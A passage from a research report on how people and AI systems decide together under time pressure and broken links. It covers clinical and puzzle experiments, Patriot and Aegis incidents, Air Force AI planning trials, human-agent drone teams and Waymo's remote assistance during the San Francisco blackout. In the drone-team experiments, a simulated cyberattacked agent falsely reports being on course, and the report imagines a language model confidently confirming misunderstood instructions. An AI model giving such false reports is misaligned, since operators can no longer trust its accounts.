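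Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and then said 40% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. Part of this increase may be noise, because even experts who ignore the AI will give slightly different answers two weeks later, and hurried estimates probably vary more.

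Experts judged whether the percentage was above 25, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without. Time pressure seems to have made these mistakes larger but no more frequent, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure.

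Neglect was more visible among the 35 trauma clinicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues tested. The clinicians listened to reports on simulated injured children and decided, against a countdown, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases, a screen summarised the findings as they came in and recommended a decision when the report ended. The researchers set the recommendations to be right 75% of the time. Clinicians were right in about 56% of decisions without AI and in 64% to 68% with the summary and recommendation. They took no longer to decide with this help.

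In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, the clinician moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared and contradicted the clinician's answer, clinicians corrected themselves 15 times and kept the wrong answer 51 times. Even when clinicians answered before the recommendation was due and never changed their answer, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% without AI. The advice itself may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

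The table compares the three experiments in which the accuracy of the AI alone is known. The puzzle figures are scores that include half marks.

| Task | Time pressure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien puzzles, advice first | None | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| Alien puzzles, advice first | Timer | 51% | 70% | 74% |
| Matching faces | 10 seconds' viewing | 68% | 92% | 80% |
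| Matching faces | 2 seconds' viewing | 63% | 92% | 78% |
| Trauma decisions | Countdown | 56% | 75% | 64–68% |

People did better with AI than without it in every row of the table, but they outperformed the AI only on the puzzles, where they could check its explanation against rules on the screen. In the face matching task, the photographs disappeared before the system gave its answer, so people could only compare the answer with their memory.

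Instant advice may be especially hard to resist. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people who received immediate AI guidance averaged 87.1% accuracy when the guidance was correct, and 50.2% when it was deceptive and their workload was high. These two figures don't show how much of the difference came from the workload and how much from the bad advice.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down with guided missiles. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because they have similar modes but the Army and Navy use them differently. In the manual mode, the crew decides what each object on the radar is. In the semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats and a person decides whether to fire. In the automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops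 it.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot and warned that operators would have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. Formally this was a hybrid decision, but the operator added little protection. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who called a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff "de facto a fully automated system".

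Haste was one of several causes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. Critics also said training relied on rote drills. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews another reason to trust it.

The Navy leaves more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help to identify a radar contact and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

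The Patriot crews accepted a wrong identification, and the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one. Giving people more of the decision can therefore reduce over-reliance on automation, but under stress they may still overlook good information. The incidents don't show which approach is safer, because that depends on how many correct decisions crews made under each.

Time pressure can also change how people treat missing data. Air defence systems send an electronic query to identify friendly aircraft, but a missing reply may only mean that the equipment is faulty. A 1991 Navy training manual acknowledged this and told crews to send other aircraft to investigate. If time was short, however, the manual said "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In some sepsis models, by contrast, a missing test is treated as a normal result.

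### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on military planning in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first sprint, a two-week event in April 2025, brought American and Canadian operators together with software developers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

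In DASH 2, later that year, seven teams built software to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, with similar accuracy. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

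Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the experiments, described a smaller difference in the number of options. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Claude as saying that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's options were not viable. For example, it could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

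DASH 3 involved more complex plans, such as routes for a bomber and the aircraft supporting it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the service's own account, reports that AI produced plans in under a minute and that up to 97% of them were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. This compares the best software with typical human performance, so the difference between typical software and typical people may be smaller.

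Faster planning also leaves people with more to check. In DASH 2, two companies' software tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. Nobody could examine them all in that time, so a commander would have to look at only a few or trust the software to select the best. The service's accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 do not report how long people took to check the options or how many bad ones they caught.

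Neither account mentions degraded data or failed links. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced problems such as closed airfields by hand. The results therefore apply to fast decisions with working systems and provide little evidence about what would happen if an enemy jammed communications or fed the software false data. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, MASH. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said early trends again showed much faster decisions, while analysis continued.

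### Do machines gain most under stress?

Computers don't tire, and Hua and colleagues note that face recognition systems can return accurate results in a fraction of a second. The AI's advantage should therefore grow as people come under more strain. In the puzzle experiment, the timer increased the AI's lead over unaided people from 4 points to 19. In the face matching task, cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two increased the lead from about 25 points to 30.

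But the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy in both experiments, so only the people's performance could get worse. Real emergencies often combine time pressure with unfamiliar or missing inputs, which can sharply reduce an AI's accuracy. A 19-point drop in the AI's score on the puzzles would have erased its lead over people working against the timer.

People also do worse with poor information. The doctors in the Boston emergency study lost more accuracy than the AI when records contained little information. A person is more likely to have an advantage when they have information the software lacks, such as cloud over the target, but they still need enough time to notice the problem and act on it.

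Time pressure can also make people rely more on a hybrid system's AI just as the AI gets worse. In the puzzle experiment, the AI failed to recommend the best medicine 40% of the time. Suppose an emergency doubled this to 80%. People without a timer copied 41% of these poor recommendations, so they would copy a poor answer in 33% of all puzzles, up from 16%. The timer raised copying to 59%, which would bring the figure to 47%. This assumes that people don't notice the AI getting worse. They might notice and copy less, but time pressure would leave them less time to check its answers.

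## Teams of people and software agents when equipment and communication fail

The experiments described so far mostly paired one person with one AI. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found the same arrangement in 34 of the 54 experimental studies they reviewed. In a larger team, someone whose screen goes blank can get the missing numbers from a colleague, who may be software, but this takes time and attention.

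Nancy Cooke and colleagues at Arizona State University study teams of people and software agents in a simulation where three operators fly a drone and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer works the camera. None of them sees all the information, and they communicate only by text chat. For each photograph, the navigator sends the pilot the details of the target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and has about a dozen targets.

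The pilot can be a person, a software agent or an experimenter posing as a software agent. A team with a software pilot is a hybrid system that can't return to manual control, because the people can't fly the drone. The software also needs information from them to photograph anything.

### Software, novice and expert pilots

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 teams, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. The software pilot was a cognitive model, a program that used about 2,400 if-then rules to imitate the steps of human thinking. The novice pilots were as new to the task as their teammates. The expert pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

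The software pilot's English was so limited that its teammates received templates for their messages. They were warned not to write "A=50-200", for example, because "A" could mean airspeed or altitude. If the photographer sent an altitude for the current target while the navigator was describing the next target, the pilot might apply the altitude to the wrong one.

The table shows the average scores. Each score starts at 1,000 and drops with mistakes and delays.

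| Score | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own performance | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Team's performance over a mission | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Team's efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

The software flew worse than the novices and its teams handled each target less efficiently, but there was no reliable difference between the two groups' mission scores. The software's own score was 608, though the same program had scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple software teammates. Much of its trouble therefore probably came from working with people. A developer who had tested it only with other software would have concluded that it was better than a novice.

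In four of its 50 missions, the software pilot stopped responding to its teammates, even when their messages were clear. Cooke and colleagues replaced those scores with statistical estimates, so their comparison describes teams whose software pilot was working. Scoring those four missions as zero would lower the average score from 293 to roughly 270, still above the novice teams, but a real team would have lost its only pilot in each of them.

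The researchers also injected problems they called roadblocks, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of overcoming one were 4.2 times as high for expert-led teams as for novice teams, and about 6.9 times as high as for teams with the software pilot. For example, if novice teams overcame half of their roadblocks, expert-led teams would overcome 81% and software-piloted teams 38%. The difference between novice and software-piloted teams could be due to chance, and Cooke and colleagues treat the two as equal. But with only ten teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

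### Rigid and erratic communication

The researchers' explanation is that teams with the software pilot communicated too rigidly to adapt and novice teams too erratically, while expert-led teams fell in between. To measure this, they recorded which of the three members sent a message in each minute of a mission. They then compared every minute with every other minute and counted a match when all three members had done the same in both. A match can stand alone or belong to a run, as when minutes 25 to 28 repeat the pattern of minutes 5 to 8. The measure, called determinism, is the share of matches that belong to runs:

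determinism = matches in runs / all matches

Determinism is the percentage of matches that belong to runs. In three example teams, it was 52% with the software pilot, 47% with the expert and 34% with a novice.

This measure doesn't account for the content of messages, and it counts shared silence as a match. The example team with the software pilot scored high partly because nobody wrote anything for stretches of time. A team waiting for a pilot that doesn't answer would also look rigid, even if its members were flexible.

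*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* (Grimm, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares the same three kinds of team using a different measure, entropy. Entropy is higher when a team goes through more patterns of activity and divides its time more evenly among them. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of time spent in each pattern. A team that stays in one pattern scores 0, and one that splits its time equally among four scores 2. Communication varied more in expert-led teams than in the other two.

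Novice teams were erratic by the first measure and lacked variety by the second. They may have switched unpredictably among a few patterns, which would explain both results. In that case, they needed a wider range of responses, and a steadier rhythm alone would not have helped much.

Expert-led teams also gave more status updates, averaging 25.5, compared with 19.3 in novice teams and 14.9 in teams with the software pilot. Members of both kinds of all-human team asked fewer questions in the last mission than in the first, which suggests they had learned to offer information before anyone requested it. Teams with the software pilot showed no such decline, although they had asked few questions to begin with.

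One slow communicator may affect the whole team. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, notes that a software pilot failed to anticipate what its teammates needed to know, and that they seemed not to anticipate what it needed either. Lematta compares this with Chiou and Lee's experiment on simulated hospital scheduling, in which people shared fewer resources with a less cooperative software partner.

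People's beliefs about a teammate also affect how the team works. In Demir, McNeese and Cooke's *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, the pilot was always human, but the researchers told half the teams that it was software. Those teams made more suggestions to the pilot, planned less and handled targets less efficiently. Some of the rigidity in the later comparison may therefore have come from what people expected of software.

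The three-way comparison can't show that communication caused the expert-led teams' success, because their pilots also flew better. The group ran a stronger test in a later training study, which changed how teams communicated but not the pilot's skill.

### Breaking the displays, the links and the pilot

For their later experiments, the researchers replaced the software pilot with an experimenter in another room and told participants that the pilot was an AI. This method, known as a Wizard of Oz experiment, let them make the "agent" fail at planned times. The experimenter otherwise imitated the real software, including the communication weaknesses that McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) described in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*.

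*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) analysed two of these experiments. In the first, 22 teams flew ten missions. Nearly every mission included a display failure and an agent failure, and there was a cyberattack at the end. The second experiment, with 30 teams, added a cut communication link and a gradual loss of power to all the screens. The table lists the main failures.

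| Failure | What happens | How the team can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost display | Flight data disappear from the pilot's or photographer's screen | Get the numbers from a teammate |
| Misunderstanding | The pilot keeps asking for the same information or applies it to the wrong target | Keep sending the right information |
| Early departure | The pilot flies on before the photographer has taken the picture | Notice and send the pilot back |
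| Cut link | The photographer can't send messages to the pilot | Relay them through the navigator |
| Cyberattack | The pilot heads for an enemy location and reports that it is on course | Notice the false report and alert an intelligence officer |

A failure can trigger an alert for one teammate but not for another. When the link is cut, the photographer gets an error message, but the pilot can still send messages to everyone and has no sign that anything is wrong. The cyberattack triggers no alert for anyone on the team, and the pilot's false reports make it harder to notice.

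Over the ten missions, the 22 teams got better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming agent failures. The most severe misunderstandings came mainly in the later missions, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that teams were losing patience with the agent. Teams did poorly against the cyberattack.

In *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sorted these 22 teams by performance and counted how often members offered information without being asked. The best teams did so 1.18 times a minute in normal conditions, 1.59 times during display failures and 2.04 times during agent failures. The weakest teams did so 0.94, 1.42 and 1.50 times a minute, so their rate was nearly the same in both kinds of failure. The best teams also asked more questions during failures, although the researchers had expected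 them to ask fewer. The total number of messages did not differ reliably between strong and weak teams.

These differences result partly from how Harrison and colleagues sorted the teams. One criterion was the number of failures a team overcame, and a team can overcome a misunderstanding only by resending the information. Teams that kept trying would therefore both send more messages and rank higher.

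Grimm, Gorman and colleagues timed how long a team's entropy took to rise sharply, peak and settle after each failure. In the first experiment, teams whose drone changed its behaviour sooner during agent failures handled the affected target more efficiently. The correlations were about −0.33, so speed accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The researchers tested 192 correlations, of which about ten would look significant by chance, though these were among the strongest. Strong and weak teams changed their behaviour by similar amounts when something failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flexibility distinguishes the best teams.

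In the second experiment, teams that changed their communication faster performed better when the pilot's display and the pilot itself failed together. For the cut link, Grimm and colleagues found no significant relationship between speed and performance. This result does not support the theory, which should apply here because rerouting messages is the only way around a cut link. But each team faced this failure only once, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

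### Training people to share information sooner

Of the 30 teams in the second experiment, ten had received ordinary training, ten had received coordination training and ten had received a warning about the agent's weaknesses (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*).

Coordination training took place mostly in a single 40-minute practice mission. If a teammate had not supplied necessary information, the pilot asked for it after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The pilot also passed on its own information sooner. The aim was for its teammates to pick up the habit. In the next five missions, the pilot went back to its usual, slower script.

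Teams with coordination training kept offering more information for each question they asked than either of the other groups, and they photographed targets more efficiently than teams with ordinary training. They were also more likely to overcome the agent's failures, which in this analysis were two kinds of misunderstanding and the cyberattack, but they did no better when displays, power or the communication link failed.

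Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and the warning to help with agent failures, almost the opposite of what they found. The warned teams kept more of their trust in the agent through the failures, as measured by a single question, but were no better at overcoming the failures. One reason may be that trust made little practical difference, since only the agent could fly the drone.

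Johnson and colleagues suggest that coordination training failed to help with broken equipment because it rehearsed one fixed sequence of messages. When the link from photographer to pilot fails, the team has to find a new route, and sending the usual message sooner does not help. Teams in all three groups had more trouble with this failure than with the loss of the photographer's display two missions earlier. Earlier research on all-human teams found that disrupting their routines in practice prepared them for new conditions. That kind of practice may prepare teams better for equipment failures, but Johnson and colleagues did not test it.

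This is the best evidence from the Arizona experiments that communication habits can make teams more resilient, because the researchers randomly assigned teams to the training and all the teams later worked with the same kind of pilot. The result is still modest, since each group faced only about 30 agent failures in total and the benefit appeared where the researchers had not predicted it. Another experiment would need to confirm it before anyone redesigned a training programme around it.

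### Language models as teammates

A current language model would understand "A=50-200" if the context made the meaning clear. Models have improved greatly since 2024, when Harrison and colleagues wrote that models such as ChatGPT could not yet replace a human teammate. The original software pilot's limited English is therefore weak evidence of how well a new one would understand its teammates.

Expert pilots helped their teams by asking for information early and passing it on before anyone requested it. A language model can be fluent without doing either. In the clinical tests described earlier, language models gathered much less of the available information in later rounds than in the first. A language model that did this as a pilot would leave its team with the same information gaps as the old agent did.

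The later Arizona experiments don't settle the matter, because their "agents" were people imitating the old software and its mistakes. A language model may fail differently. For example, it might misunderstand an instruction but confirm it in clear, confident English. Its teammates would have to notice a false report, as in the cyberattack, rather than an obvious repeated request for the same information.

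It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other kinds of team. Hughes and Habli sorted the studies in their review by how team members depended on each other, divided their roles and communicated. They found several distinct types of team and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. Every study used teams with only one person or only one AI, so none covered a control room where several people work with several agents.

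Researchers could test a language model directly in the Arizona simulation by giving it the pilot's role, cutting its link to the photographer, and comparing its team with a human pilot's team facing the same failure. The other two members would have to be people, because the old agent scored 889 with software teammates but only 608 with human ones.

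## Remote supervision when links and power fail

When the Arizona researchers cut the link between photographer and pilot, teams could still relay messages through the navigator. A driverless taxi has nobody on board who could work around a cut link. If its software cannot decide with confidence how to proceed, it sends a question over the mobile network to an employee in another city or country. This is remote assistance, a form of deferral in which the AI makes nearly all the decisions and remote staff answer questions about the rest.

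Few cars need help at the same moment, so a small staff can support a large fleet. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

Remote supervision works only while the link is up and a supervisor is free to answer. These conditions rarely fail together on an ordinary day, but a power cut can remove both, because mobile phone masts lose electricity and hundreds of cars may need help at dark traffic lights at about the same time. Remote supervision therefore adds a point of failure that a car with a driver inside doesn't have.

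Remote assistants also can't do everything a driver could. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says state rules distinguish a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who only gives the car information, advice or new goals. Waymo told Congress that it does not use remote driving on the road. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's suggestion. Some staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

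### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire started a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross. Sometimes the software first asks a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo said this caused no notable problems in the first hours of the outage. At about 3 pm it started calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about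 5:55 pm and hurried to park the cars or return them to the depot.

By Waymo's count, its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays to a backlog created by "a concentrated spike" in requests.

Michele Riva, an engineer, was a minute from home when his Waymo stopped in front of a junction full of people crossing. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports that Riva tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked.

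The consequences were worse for the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of two incidents. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo on its way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a building fire in Chinatown, and the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo still blocked one of the crews. The dispatcher who called about it was on hold at 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53.

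Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked that the company take its cars off the streets.

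### How many cars stopped

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo conceded that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but kept the number of stops confidential (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It released the number three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

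SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. The filing counts stops, and a car could stop several times. Waymo added that many stops may have been unrelated to dark signals, since a car stuck in heavy traffic for two minutes also counts as a stop.

The count may also understate the disruption, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can work out the total delay.

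SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved a Waymo blocking a bus or tram, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. The total of 42 is certainly too low, because city staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to write reports. The harm the cars did is also hard to separate from the harm the blackout would have done anyway.

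Waymo and the city disagree on some details. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four. Waymo reported no notable trouble at dark signals before 5 pm, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo out of the way of other crews. Both accounts of the timing may be correct, since that car might have stopped because of the emergency scene rather than a dark signal.

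The stops raise the question of whether these cars should be called Level 4, since a Level 4 car is supposed to cope without a human. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the standard that defines the levels, argued before the blackout that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, might be better described as Level 3. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he wrote that the pictures from San Francisco showed why the standard needs a minimum requirement for a safe stop.

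### A dead link or a long queue

Waymo's blog post and filing attributed the delays to the number of requests and did not mention the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular service, and experts at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with their assistants.

Smith listed other possible causes. Assistants might have given advice that the cars rejected, or Waymo might have managed its queue badly, for example by assigning requests in a poor order, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

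The dispatchers' phone calls are good evidence that Waymo had too few people available. The calls reached Waymo and then waited for an answer, so a dead network can't explain the wait. Waymo told the supervisors in March that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the emergency hotline. The network may still have made matters worse, but Waymo has published nothing that would show by how much.

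The cause matters because a backup network can help when a car can't reach the remote assistants, but more assistants are needed when they are all busy.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company has 20 assistants, each of whom handles one request a minute. On a normal day the cars send 5 requests a minute, so the assistants are idle three-quarters of the time and nobody waits long. If cars ran into trouble independently, more than 20 requests would arrive in one minute only about once in 23 years. A manager might reasonably conclude that the company has too many assistants.

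In a blackout, many of the cars need help at once. If requests rise to 30 a minute and the assistants still answer 20, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one must wait 15 minutes behind them.

If requests arrive at rate *a* and staff can answer them at rate *c*, a request that arrives *t* minutes into the surge waits *t*(*a*/*c* − 1) minutes. Here, each minute of the surge adds half a minute to the wait. The last column of the table shows how long the backlog takes to clear if requests then fall back to 5 a minute.

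| Length of surge | Backlog | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 550 | 27.5 minutes | 37 minutes |

Waymo kept its service running for about 55 minutes after requests surged. The table doesn't describe Waymo's real queue, but it shows why cars could still block streets after the company stopped taking passengers. By the table's figures, stopping after ten minutes would have left a backlog less than a fifth as large.

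A weak link also lengthens the queue. If poor connections stretch each answer from 60 to 90 seconds, the same 20 assistants can handle only 13.3 requests a minute. After half an hour at 30 requests a minute, 500 requests are waiting and a new one waits 37.5 minutes, two and a half times as long as with 60-second answers. A modest surge during a modest network problem could therefore cause longer delays than either would alone.

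The order in which assistants answer cars also matters. Smith noticed some robotaxis in San Francisco blocking others. If ten cars are lined up at a junction, answering the nine at the back won't free them until the one in front moves. A system that handles each car separately can therefore keep its assistants busy without clearing the road. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a way to prioritize urgent problems.

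### Letting the cars decide more

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests. It introduced these requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they worked in smaller outages. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that receive this information cross dark signals "more decisively". The company also alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner.

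In the example, cutting requests from 30 to 15 a minute would prevent any backlog. Doubling the staff to 40 would too, but the company would have to pay the extra 20 people every day. Unlike extra staff, fewer requests also help when the network is down, so cutting requests addresses both likely causes.

It also removes a check, and the added risk depends on how often assistants stopped a car from doing something dangerous. The 7,000 crossings can't be used to work this out, because they include crossings that an assistant had confirmed. If assistants had prevented one dangerous crossing in a thousand, removing the check would allow about seven on a day like 20 December. If they had always agreed with the car, removing it would add no risk. Neither the blog post nor the filing reports how often assistants prevented a dangerous crossing, which is the figure needed to judge whether the remedy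 is safe.

Marking a region works only if the information reaches the cars before they lose the network. It also covers only dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might face rubble in the road, gas leaks and people waving them away from collapsed buildings, as well as dark signals. A car that could cross dark junctions more decisively would still need help with the rest, or would need to detect that it needed help.

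Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to provide "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. A size threshold makes sense because a larger fleet sends remote staff more questions in the same emergency, which lengthens the queue. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote operations.

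Axios reports that Koopman also said Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials to take part. San Francisco similarly asked the CPUC for emergency plans that city agencies help to review, exercises to test those plans, and requirements that grow with the fleet. The city pointed out that in June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on the phone over five calls without getting an effective response.

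#### Construction zones and the freeway order

Later events supported Koopman's demand for proof, though they did not involve dark signals. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction on its freeway driving in California. Waymo made corrections, paused freeway rides across the country and gradually resumed them from late July.

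On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions kept happening. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended its driverless freeway service in other states.

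This shows that a software correction can leave a problem unsolved, so announcing one is weak evidence that the problem has gone, though it doesn't follow that the blackout update is unsafe. Remote assistance also has a limit that more staff and better networks can't remove, because a car, like any system that defers to people, requests help only when its software registers uncertainty. During the blackout, cars sent more requests than people could answer, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may send none. Reducing requests helps with the blackout problem but could make the construction problem worse, unless developers also improve how the software detects uncertainty.

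*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's own comparison with human drivers, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse over more than 270 million miles. Even if these figures are right, they mostly describe normal conditions. Crash rates also exclude incidents without a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance for half an hour.

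#### What regulators changed

California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Drafting took more than a year and a half and began well before the blackout. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size or area of operation without withdrawing its permit.

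The 30-second rule would have made the 53-minute call a clear violation, but it does not cover questions the cars send to remote assistants. In its January draft testing rules, California DMV (2026) asked companies to explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, what happens if the link fails or degrades, and how they use a backup communications network. The draft did not set a minimum number of assistants. The two-minute order also has to travel over a network, and a car in gridlock may be unable to follow it.

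The rules also require companies to report "immobilizations", but the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive. A car that blocks a lane for 15 minutes while waiting for a remote response and then drives on does not count. Of the 1,593 stops during the blackout, only about 63 could have qualified. The CPUC collects figures on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats those reports as confidential, so cities can't use them to plan for the next emergency.

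Companies have a reasonable argument against fixed staffing rules. Waymo opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars become able to handle more situations alone. A rule based on the number of cars per assistant could force a company with very capable cars to hire assistants it didn't need. A test of how quickly the company clears a simulated surge in requests for help would avoid that problem, because a company could pass it with more staff or with cars that send fewer requests.

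In May 2026, the CPUC asked Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions. In August, CPUC staff found the answer satisfactory and allowed the company to expand into more of Northern and Southern California (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout as an example. The staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. Their review covered Waymo's written plans and did not include a drill.

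### Military drones under jamming

Blackouts cut links by accident, and in war opponents also cut them deliberately by jamming the radio signals between drones and their pilots, often around the places they most want to protect. A drone that needs its pilot all the way to the target is therefore likely to lose contact just before it arrives.

In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small, remotely piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill. Jamming was one of several causes. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated that onboard automation, which can continue an attack without constant control or a stable link, raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

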